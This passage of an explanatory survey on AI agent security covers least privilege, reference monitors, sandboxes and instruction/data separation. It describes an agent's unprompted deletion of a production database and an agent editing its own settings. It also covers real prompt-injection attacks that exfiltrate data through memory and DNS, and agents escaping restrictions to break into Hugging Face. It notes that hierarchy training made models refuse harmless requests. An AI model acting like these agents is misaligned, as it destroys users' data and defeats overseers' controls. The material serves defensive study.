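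Some of these measures would have worked on their own. For instance, if the agent had been unable to open the file, the token's broad permissions would not have mattered that day.

Anyone who held the token could use it, as with a capability. But Dennis and Van Horn's design kept capabilities in a protected list, so a process could not gain one by reading a file. An API token is ordinary text, so any program that can read it can use it. An agent's real permissions therefore include those of every credential it can find. A company that lists only the rights it meant to give the agent will underestimate the worst-case damage, as PocketOS did.

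In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with minimal permissions. This helps only if the agent cannot read other people's credentials. ITPro also cites a Ping Identity analysis that found many businesses deploy agents faster than they can secure them. Ping Identity sells access-management software, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. The article gives no figure for how many agents have more rights than they need.

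Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but only if they had made it through the website's dashboard. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The change doesn't reduce what any token can do, but it gives customers two days to undo such a deletion.

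Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how a model behaves on sample tasks. They can show that a model rarely sends a deletion command, but they don't remove its permission to send one. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab also overstated the protection when he wrote that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. These tools limit what an agent can do, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

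### AgentSandbox

Narrow permissions can limit damage, but they can also block useful work. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects with AgentSandbox, a design that gives a model new, limited permissions for every task.

A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, including card numbers and addresses, and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system starts a fresh instance of the model, called an ephemeral agent, and discards it when the task is done. A data minimizer selects the tools and parts of the profile that the ephemeral agent gets. A firewall checks all traffic to and from outside services against fixed formats and rules, and a response filter checks the results before they reach the persistent agent.

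Suppose the user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service tries to get her social security number. The ephemeral agent cannot reveal the number because the data minimizer never passed it on, as it wasn't needed to book a hotel. If an attack takes control of the ephemeral agent, the attack's influence is meant to end with the task, since the next task starts with a new instance.

In the simulated bank, AgentSandbox stopped the $50 transfer. The attacker's note still misled the model into requesting it, but adding up a month's spending doesn't require sending money, so the transfer tool was not on the list for this task. The system refused the request, and the agent went back to the user's question.

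The researchers tested AgentSandbox and several other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with GPT-4o as the model. One of the other defences was a tool filter, which has the model list the tools it needs before it starts a task and removes the rest. Another was a detector that stops the agent when it flags a possible injection. The figures below are averages over the four areas.

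| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 6.8% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence. This appears to be a mistake, because 58.84% is the average share of tasks the undefended agent completed while under attack. The attack success rates for the four areas average 44.4%.

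The tool filter does little except apply least privilege to tools, yet it achieved most of the improvement that AgentSandbox did. However, the agent completed only 68 of 97 tasks with the filter, compared with 80 without a defence and 77 with AgentSandbox. Removing a whole tool is crude because a task may turn out to need it. AgentSandbox can also restrict how the agent uses a tool, which may explain why it blocked less legitimate work.

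These results do not establish a limit on damage. The data minimizer is itself a model, prompted to work out which tools the task needs, so the permissions are only as good as its choices. If it wrongly allows the transfer tool, only the firewall's fixed rules remain to stop the payment. Some tasks also require the transfer tool, such as AgentDojo's request to pay a bill from a text file. The worst-case damage then depends on which recipients and amounts the rules permit, which the success rate does not measure.

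The test was also narrow. The main comparison used one standard attack, which inserts an "important message" into what the agent reads and was not adapted to AgentSandbox. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, which are from the same period. AgentDojo measures resistance to attackers, so the results don't show how often AgentSandbox would have prevented an unprompted mistake like the one at PocketOS.

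### When permissions combine

A company might apply least privilege by splitting the invoice assistant into two agents. The reader can read and archive mail, and it writes payment requests to a queue. The payer can read the queue, check the bank balance and debit the account. Neither agent can both read email and debit the account. But if a forged invoice misleads the reader, it writes a false request to the queue and the payer pays it, even though a review of each agent's permissions would find nothing excessive.

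In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this makes least privilege insufficient. He proposes adding a rule, least autonomy, that limits both what an agent can do itself and what it can bring about through other agents. Companies would check their permissions against this rule in advance, alongside ordinary access control.

His method begins with a map of the company's systems in the form of a tree. The whole company is at the top, at depth 0, with departments and their resources below. The blast radius of two actions measures how far apart in the company the affected resources are:

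d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F ranges from 1 to 2 and reflects the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. Each extra level of depth divides the result by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so the company's structure always matters more than the data's sensitivity.

Say the mailbox belongs to the front office, and the queue and the bank account belong to finance. The sensitivity numbers are 1.2 for the mailbox, 1.5 for the queue and 1.75 for the account.

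| Resources | Smallest unit containing both | Calculation | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and bank account | Finance (depth 1) | 1.75 × 1/8 | 0.219 |
| Mailbox and queue | Whole company (depth 0) | 1.5 × 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Mailbox and bank account | Whole company (depth 0) | 1.75 × 1/2 | 0.875 |

Parisel then draws an influence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the two have a point of contact and the first agent's possible influence on the second reaches a threshold that the company sets. Two agents have a point of contact if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as running in both directions, because a reply can carry a prompt injection back to the sender. When the contact is a shared resource, he measures the influence as the largest blast radius between anything the first agent can write and anything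 the second can read.

The reader can write to the queue and, because it archives messages, to the mailbox. The payer can read the queue and the bank balance. The largest blast radius, between the mailbox and the account, is 0.875. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the graph has an arrow from the reader to the payer. The reader's "effective autonomy" then includes everything the payer is allowed to do, so a review of the reader includes the right to debit the account. The company has to authorise the arrow explicitly, and it can set a maximum blast radius for each agent's effective autonomy.

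The method also checks for agents that can influence their own approval. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests access to a restricted release and writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving the request. Both agents stay within their individual limits, but the analysis flags the pair because the first can influence the second's decision.

However, the measure can miss a path for fraud. If the company takes away the reader's right to archive mail, the reader can write only to the queue, and its largest blast radius with anything the payer reads falls to 0.219. That is below the threshold, so the arrow disappears, even though a forged invoice can still reach the payer through the queue. Parisel leaves the handover at a shared resource, where this fraud takes place, to ordinary permissions and checks. A lower threshold would bring the arrow back, but it would also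 add arrows between many agents that work together harmlessly.

Parisel's method assigns a blast radius of zero between reading a database and deleting it, because both act on the same resource. He lists this as a limitation and adds that his labels cover secrecy and integrity but not availability, which is whether people can use a system when they need it. The method might have flagged PocketOS's account-wide token for its reach across the company, if someone had recorded the token's rights as the agent's. It would not have rated deleting the production volume as worse than reading it. Parisel illustrates the theory with ten invented agents and leaves to future work how accurately the method would identify dangerous combinations in a real company.

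### How rights spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied how permissions combine, long before anyone built AI agents. They modeled a system as an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that test the matrix and then change it. One command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it, and others might create a new file or a new user. Even if each command looks reasonable by itself, a long series of them can give someone a right that nobody intended.

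"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right into an access-matrix cell that should not have it. The proof shows how to build a matrix and commands that imitate any computer program, so that the right leaks exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. An algorithm does exist for some more restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one change to the matrix, or those in which no command can create new users or files.

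This result is a reason to keep an agent's permissions fixed while it works. If nothing can change the matrix during a run, an administrator can list in advance every right the agent will have. Parisel's calculation also depends on fixed permissions. With 50 agents and 20 permitted actions each, it compares at most 980,000 pairs of actions, which takes a computer very little time. The harder problem returns if an agent can create tokens, approve requests for access or start other agents with new rights.

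Fixed permissions do not stop the fraud in the two-agent office. The reader never gains the right to debit the account, so the company would correctly conclude that no right has leaked. The payer uses its own right on the reader's behalf, as Hardy's compiler did for its user. The company can still limit the loss by restricting the payer to registered suppliers and a monthly budget. Nothing the reader writes to the queue can change those limits.

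## Where must the checks sit so that the model cannot avoid them?

A monthly budget of €650,000 protects the company only if every payment goes through the code that keeps the running total. If the invoice assistant can reach the bank another way, for example by writing and running a script, the budget limits only the payments made through the payment tool. Complete mediation, the requirement that every access be checked, depends on where developers put the check as well as on the rule it applies.

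### Rules in a prompt

A rule written in the prompt, the easiest place to put one, meets none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. If a developer adds "never pay an account that is not in the supplier register" to the instructions, the model will usually comply. But no step compares the model's tool call with the rule before the tool runs, so nothing invokes the rule. The rule isn't tamperproof, because any later text in the context, including a fraudster's email, can weaken its influence on the output. And to verify it, someone would have to know how the model responds to every possible context.

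*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four agents that keep such rules in text files and load them into the context. It classifies the rules as suggestions, because only the model applies them and later text can override them. The rule that failed to protect PocketOS's database was this kind of rule.

The check therefore has to run in code outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "action boundary" for all the interfaces through which an agent can reach something worth protecting, including files, commands, network connections and stored data such as a long-term memory. Several checks along this boundary can together serve as the reference monitor, as long as they cover every relevant action before it happens and the agent can't go around them.

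### One payment, four places to stop it

Suppose the model outputs a call to pay 1,840 euros to a stationery supplier. The payment tool, a small program on the office server, reads the company's banking key from a file and sends a request to the bank over the internet. Code could stop the payment at four points.

The tool gateway is the part of the harness that receives tool calls and passes them to the tools. At this point the request still names a payee and an amount, so the gateway can look up the account in the register and compare the amount with the cap. It has no information about what the tool does afterwards. This is a minor limitation for a payment tool that the company wrote itself, but a serious one if the agent can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The gateway might then receive the command "run cleanup.sh", whose effect depends on a script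 that the agent may have written a minute earlier.

The next place a check can sit is the system call. The payment tool must go through the kernel to open the key file, connect to the bank and send data. The kernel can identify the calling process, its user account, and the file or network address requested. It can block every process except the payment tool from opening the key file, including scripts and any programs they start. But it can't distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry, because both are sent as encrypted bytes to the same address.

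The company can also put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that can reach only selected parts of the machine's files and network. A virtual machine simulates a complete computer with its own kernel. Either one restricts the harness, the tools and the scripts together, whichever the model uses. However, it controls only what crosses its boundary, so it does not stop the agent from using the banking key if the key is also inside.

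The last point is the network exit, usually a proxy, which is a program that forwards traffic to the internet. A simple proxy checks the name of the destination and refuses everything except, say, the bank and the mail server. If the proxy can also decrypt the traffic, it can read the contents of a request, such as the amount of a payment. *httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental tool that runs a coding agent behind a proxy of this kind, with rules that the user writes for individual web requests. By default, the tool blocks all other traffic except DNS, the lookups that turn site names into network addresses. Checks at the network exit cannot prevent the agent from deleting a local file.

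These checks work best together. If the kernel lets only the payment tool read the file that holds the banking key, a script that contacts the bank directly has no key to pay with. Payments then have to go through the gateway, which can enforce the rules about payees and amounts.

### The semantic gap

The company's policy is about payments, suppliers and secrets, while the kernel handles bytes, files and addresses. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. On an ordinary computer, designers handle it by placing each rule at a layer that has the information to enforce it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a web browser. The kernel decides which files the browser may write, and the browser decides which website receives which cookie, a piece of data that can keep a user logged in. The kernel can't make the second decision because it doesn't keep track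 of websites. Agents lack these layers because the model turns a request in plain language directly into a low-level action. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checking only the final tool call can therefore leave gaps.

The mismatch is especially awkward for agents that operate a browser as a person does, by clicking and typing. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a sandbox for these agents. One example rule lets the agent check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. To enforce this rule on the agent's tools, the developer would have to write it in terms of clicks. But a click at (246, 1023) might open an email on one page and delete it on another, and its effect also changes with the size of the screen. The researchers also tried stopping an agent from going directly to a site, but it found the site with a search engine and clicked on the result.

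CeLLMate checks the requests an agent's browser sends to websites, rather than the agent's clicks. A website's data normally changes only when the browser sends the site a request, and a request has a more stable meaning than a click. On GitLab, for example, submitting data to one address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button the agent clicked.

The software must still identify which action each request performs. Meng and colleagues propose that every website publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions. For Amazon, one address maps to ViewCart, another to UpdateCart and a third to PlaceOrder. The site's developers or a trusted third party then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. An extension in the user's browser intercepts each request, looks up the action and applies the policy.

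The $50 rule took more work than this suggests. The total appears only on Amazon's checkout page, so the extension has to read it there and store it until the order goes out. If the agent changed a quantity and ordered before the page had updated, the extension would check the old total, so a second small program slows the agent down. The agent could also place two orders of $49 each, so the extension can count orders too. When Amazon redesigns the page, somebody may have to update the sitemap. The rule therefore still depends partly on the page, even though the check happens at the request.

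Meng and colleagues tested CeLLMate's enforcement with a policy that allowed an agent to read and write GitLab issues, which are entries for bugs and tasks. They wrote 12 scripts that acted like an agent under an attacker's complete control, with goals such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. CeLLMate blocked all 12. This is better evidence for a barrier than a low attack success rate with one model, because the result doesn't depend on any model's resistance. But each attack needed an action that the policy didn't allow. The test did not cover harm through allowed actions, such as writing something harmful in an issue comment.

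ceLLMate added a modest delay. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. The extension used about 25 megabytes of memory. Writing and maintaining sitemaps is probably a larger burden. The researchers wrote theirs by hand for 51 GitLab functions.

Meng and colleagues write that when a sitemap is incomplete, protection falls back to what it would have been without ceLLMate. Fail-safe defaults would instead require the extension to refuse any request it didn't recognise. CeLLMate also doesn't cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates, because their messages often have formats that only the site's own software can interpret.

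The design does refuse access by default to websites that the task doesn't involve. That matters because an agent can read data on one page and type it into another, which gets around the same-origin policy that browsers use to stop one site's content from reading another's data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each site as a separate trust zone that the browser should keep isolated. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they differ widely in how they let the agent interact with web content.

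Developers who choose to check web requests can still intercept them in several places. An extension is easy to install and has detailed information about the page, but another extension could interfere with it. Code inside the browser would give the strongest guarantee, but the browser's maker would have to add it or someone would have to maintain a modified browser. A firewall outside the browser can block traffic reliably, but its rules are coarse and may affect other programs.

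### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents mostly work with files and shell commands, which operating systems have long been able to restrict. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

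Network traffic from Claude Code's sandbox goes through a proxy outside it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox's file and network limits also apply to every program a command starts. The operating system enforces these limits, so Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user to approve each one. Anthropic argues that both kinds of limit are necessary, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and get network access.

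Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a setting that keeps shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool from reading it. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to outside tools) run with the user's full access.

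Developers who want a single barrier can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that the agent can still leak any data it can read if it has some network access, and can change the project's code if the project folder is writable.

Some of the defaults put convenience ahead of complete mediation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting. Some programs also don't work inside the sandbox, so when a command fails there, the model may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a second model decides, the software refuses, or the command runs without anyone being asked. If the user has already given general approval for that kind of command, the approval also covers the second attempt. In the settings, a user can turn off both the retries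 outside the sandbox and the default of running commands when the sandbox can't start.

Those settings need protection as well. A downloaded project can contain a settings file that someone else wrote. Since version 2.1.285, a project's file can no longer turn the second attempt back on after the user has disabled it in her personal settings. A project's file also can't switch off the limits on files. If the user switches them off, a sandboxed command can rewrite Claude Code's settings and give itself more access the next time it runs.

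### OpenClaw and three relatives

Pirch and colleagues tested whether the barriers in four widely used agents hold. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It takes requests through messaging apps, has access to files and online accounts, and can install "skills", which are packages written by other people that contain instructions and sometimes programs. By late April 2026, a public list of its security flaws had more than 100 entries, five of them critical.

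The researchers compare such agents to operating systems part by part:

| Agent | Operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Runtime (the harness) | Kernel | Mediates requests |
| Tools | System calls | Functions on offer |
| Skills | Programs | Units that someone can install |
| Context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk storage | Permanent storage |
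| Message gateway | Network | Communication |
| Timers | Scheduler | Starts planned work |

The model is like a user who might fall for a phishing email, and the runtime has to enforce the policy even when the model is fooled. Operating systems let users delete their own files, but an agent's runtime has to be stricter, because the files the model might delete belong to somebody else.

The agents also lack a separation that operating systems have. In many agents, the tools, the memory, the file access and the loop that runs the model all have the same rights. There is often no better-protected layer underneath that can block a request.

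Pirch and colleagues chose the most popular agent of each of four types. OpenClaw is built for broad use. IronClaw is a reimplementation designed for security, which can run tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot's core loop is under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container. The researchers mostly kept the recommended default settings but switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

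Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. To avoid relying on the agent's own account of what had happened, they attached small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel with a mechanism called eBPF. These programs recorded events such as a write to a protected file, but didn't block them. The monitor had to follow every program that a process started, including programs in containers, or it would have missed some events.

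In each of the 16 attack scenarios, the attacker could either send the agent messages or supply a malicious skill. Pirch and colleagues tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if one trial worked, so the results show which attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. The table gives the number of successful attacks, with all four agents using the model Qwen3.5-122B.

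| What the attacks tested | Scenarios | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) |
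| Total | 16 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Every attack succeeded against OpenClaw. Only seven succeeded against IronClaw, the agent designed for security, partly because it lacks some of the features that the attacks needed. Just 12 attack scenarios applied to IronClaw, while 15 applied to Nanobot, where seven also succeeded. Nanobot therefore did slightly better than IronClaw, but only with a sandbox that many of its users may never turn on.

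The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most useful for deciding where to put checks, because NemoClaw runs the same agent inside a container with a network filter. The container and filter stopped five attacks, which tried to change the agent's code and configuration, collect passwords and other secrets on the machine, or make the agent fetch an arbitrary web page. They stopped none of the five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory, because all of that data was on the same side of the barrier.

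None of the four agents prevented one user from getting another user's data, or an attacker from making the agent send messages to strangers. A kernel normally uses accounts to keep two people's files apart, so when an agent stores everyone's conversations under a single account, the kernel lets the agent open any of them. The check belongs in the runtime, which can identify the person who sent the request.

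Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw and from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the IronClaw result, but the drop on OpenClaw was large. OpenClaw's barriers hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the model's behavior. However, the researchers did not adapt their OpenClaw attacks to the new model. In one IronClaw test, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at first, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal.

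According to Pirch and colleagues, developers can readily adopt sandboxing and network-interface filtering, but other mechanisms need adapting. An operating system gives each process its own memory, whereas all of an agent's tools put their results into one shared context. The researchers suggest giving each tool call or skill a separate context with only the data it needs, and passing results between them through explicit channels. Skills could declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, but people who see too many permission requests tend to approve them all. The researchers also recommend keeping logs in storage that only the runtime can write to and that nobody can alter without detection.

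Making the trusted core smaller, as Nanobot's developer did by moving most functions into tools, helps only if those tools then have fewer rights. The no-execute bit, which separates data from instructions, is the hardest mechanism to adapt because a model receives both as text.

### Eleven attacks on real products

These were laboratory tests, but attacks on commercial agents show many of the same failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven of these attacks by the principles they violated, and most appear under more than one principle.

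| Principle | Attacks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data does not go where the policy forbids | 11 | All of them |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, computer-use agents |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, command-line tools |
| Tamper resistance of the TCB | 2 | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, computer-use agents |

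The counts are approximate, because the paper's descriptions of the Cursor and ChatGPT memory attacks list more violations than its table does. Ten of the eleven attacks come from a single researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote Christodorescu and colleagues' longer analysis of the same cases. Every attack involves a leak or some other forbidden flow, which may partly reflect what he looks for.

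ChatGPT's memory feature is an example of a tampered trusted computing base (TCB). It stores information about the user for use in later conversations. In one attack, a malicious document or website caused ChatGPT's Mac app to store an attacker's instructions as a memory. The app then sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, and continued to do so after the user had finished with the document or website. The memory had become part of the TCB because the app trusted it as a record of what the user wanted, even though text from strangers could change it.

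The fix Christodorescu and colleagues describe checks the web addresses the app connects to. This makes it harder to get data out, but it doesn't stop a stranger's text from getting into the memory. To prevent that, they recommend that the app clean new memories before storing them, or at least ask the user to confirm them.

Amp, a coding agent, had a similar weakness. An attacker could make it edit its own settings file and then run unauthorised commands. This flaw is easier to fix because an agent can do its work without permission to change its settings, whereas a memory it couldn't write to would be of little use.

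In the Claude Code attack, the software asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it exempted one network tool that seemed harmless. The attack used that tool's DNS lookups to send out secrets from the developer's machine. The paper lists this case under least privilege and information flow. It was arguably also a failure of complete mediation, because data could leave by a route that had no effective check.

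### Agents that look for a way out

An agent might also search on its own for a route around the checks, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 before they broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that escape to incomplete mediation, because the restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not an indirect one.

This diagnosis is correct, but it would be correct after almost any escape, because an escape always shows that some path lacked an effective check. Engineers need to find such paths before the agent does, and the paper offers some grounds for thinking they can. With an explicit policy, each decision has a stated reason, and engineers can compare the policy and the code that enforces it with a specification instead of only testing them against known attacks. They can't analyse a model's behaviour in this way.

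Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small because engineers can analyze a small program more thoroughly than a large one. Any service an agent can reach from inside its sandbox may be able to act on the agent's behalf, so engineers have to examine those services as well as the sandbox. The invoice assistant needs the mailbox, the supplier register and the bank. A coding agent that installs software from the internet depends on far more code, most of which the agent's developers did not write.

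## Can instructions and data be kept apart inside a model?

Checks at the gateway, the kernel and the network exit all act after the model has proposed an action. A fraudster's email would do less harm if it never influenced the proposal, but the model would then have to treat the email as data and never as instructions. Computers already separate instructions from data in memory and in databases, and researchers have spent several years trying to train language models to do the same.

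### Where the separation works

A processor keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the attacker gets the processor to run it as code. To prevent this, the operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Outside input can land only in writable memory, and the processor checks the mark whenever it fetches an instruction. The check doesn't depend on what the bytes contain, so an attacker can't get past it by choosing them cleverly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an attacker can still misuse code already in executable memory, but can no longer add his own.

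Databases had a similar problem. Suppose a program looks up suppliers by pasting the name from an invoice into a command in SQL, the usual database language. Single quotation marks in the command show where the name starts and ends. If the name contains one, the database reads the rest of the name as part of the command. The apostrophe in O'Brien therefore causes an error, and an attacker can use the same flaw to add their own command.

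With a prepared statement, the program sends the command and the name separately. It first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure. The program then sends the name, and the database compares it with the entries in the register. Because the parsing is already finished, nothing in the name can become a command, whatever characters it contains.

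In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace flaws that come from mixing instructions with data back to the telephone network, which once signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the voice line. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls until phone companies separated the signals from the voices. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that structural changes fixed these flaws, while attempts to recognise malicious input did not.

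### A single stream of tokens

A language model has one input, a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness adds special tokens to mark where the developer's instructions, the user's request and each tool result begin. But those marks are part of the same sequence, and the model computes its output from all of it. No circuit stops the model from treating the text of an email as instructions. A parser can't separate instructions from data either, because natural language has no grammar that distinguishes commands from content. For example, "Please confirm receipt" could be a user's instruction to the assistant or a supplier's request to the user.

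In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example with no attacker. They told a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-medium, to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it.

They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Let g(s, d) be the distribution of a model's outputs when s is its instruction and d is its data, and let x be a short extra request, the probe. The separation score is the average of

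D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

over many examples, where D measures how much two distributions differ. If the model treats a request in the data exactly like one in the instructions, the two distributions are the same and the score is zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so the researchers used probes with unmistakable answers. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a business report, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score considers only the probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions, and is the share of those that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions.

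The test set has 9,160 examples. Each cell below gives separation first and utility second.

| Model | Plain | With the best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
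| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) brought separation close to 100%, but the models then also ignored many requests they should have followed. GPT-4 did well on both scores with a good prompt. However, the researchers had used GPT-4 to write much of the test, and it still answered hundreds of probes in the data after being explicitly told not to.

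The low plain scores partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers put the data where a user's message normally goes, and developers train models to answer users. The models are also old, and the probes are harmless questions, so the scores don't measure resistance to an attack. The larger models in a family did no better than the smaller ones, and Zverev and colleagues concluded that the solution probably requires changing the architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) tries such a change, giving the same token a different internal representation depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The model then receives an exact mark on every token, but it still has to learn how to use it.

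### Training a boundary

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full privileges. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's message first, then the user's, then the results of tools. When an instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one, they trained it to ignore the lower-priority instruction and answer as if it had never seen it. The training improved resistance to attempts to extract the developer's instructions by 63%, and it also improved resistance to some kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. However, the model also refused some harmless requests.

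Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formula. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go down the levels. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that level i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For the invoice assistant, the developer's rule allows only responses that pay registered suppliers, and the user's request narrows these to paying the stationery invoice. None of the remaining responses would satisfy an email demanding payment to an unregistered account, so the model should ignore that demand. Taken literally, though, the formula settles conflicts between instructions without establishing whether a stranger may give any, so the email could still add any demand that nobody has ruled out, such as forwarding a copy of the supplier register.

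Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while a second model kept searching for messages that defeated its latest version. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the hierarchy still failed in about one case in eight. In ordinary chat, raters preferred the trained model slightly less often.

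The ranking also depends on the harness labeling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches models to give more weight to text with a privileged label. If the harness mislabels a stranger's text as privileged, the training increases the stranger's influence.

StruQ imitates the prepared statement more closely. The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, an ordinary program that joins them with reserved delimiter tokens. The front end also deletes any copy of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge the exact delimiters. The model is fine-tuned on examples with extra instructions in the data, which it learns to ignore. With both measures in place, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's internals to optimise its wording still succeeded 58% of the time, down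 from 97%.

StruQ trains the model only on correct answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) gives the model an answer to the real instruction and an answer to the injected one, and trains it to prefer the first. In tests, no hand-written attacks succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Later attacks succeeded much more often. According to Narisetty and colleagues, one team raised its success rate against StruQ to about 100% on one benchmark, and against SecAlign to 88% on that benchmark and 46% on another. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), by a second team, presents an attack designed around the models' architecture that reached 85–95% at best. The paper also describes how SecAlign uses delimiters and a filter much as StruQ does. The filter is ordinary code and works every time. The weakness is in the next step, which relies on training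 to make the model respect the delimiters.

### When the attacker adapts

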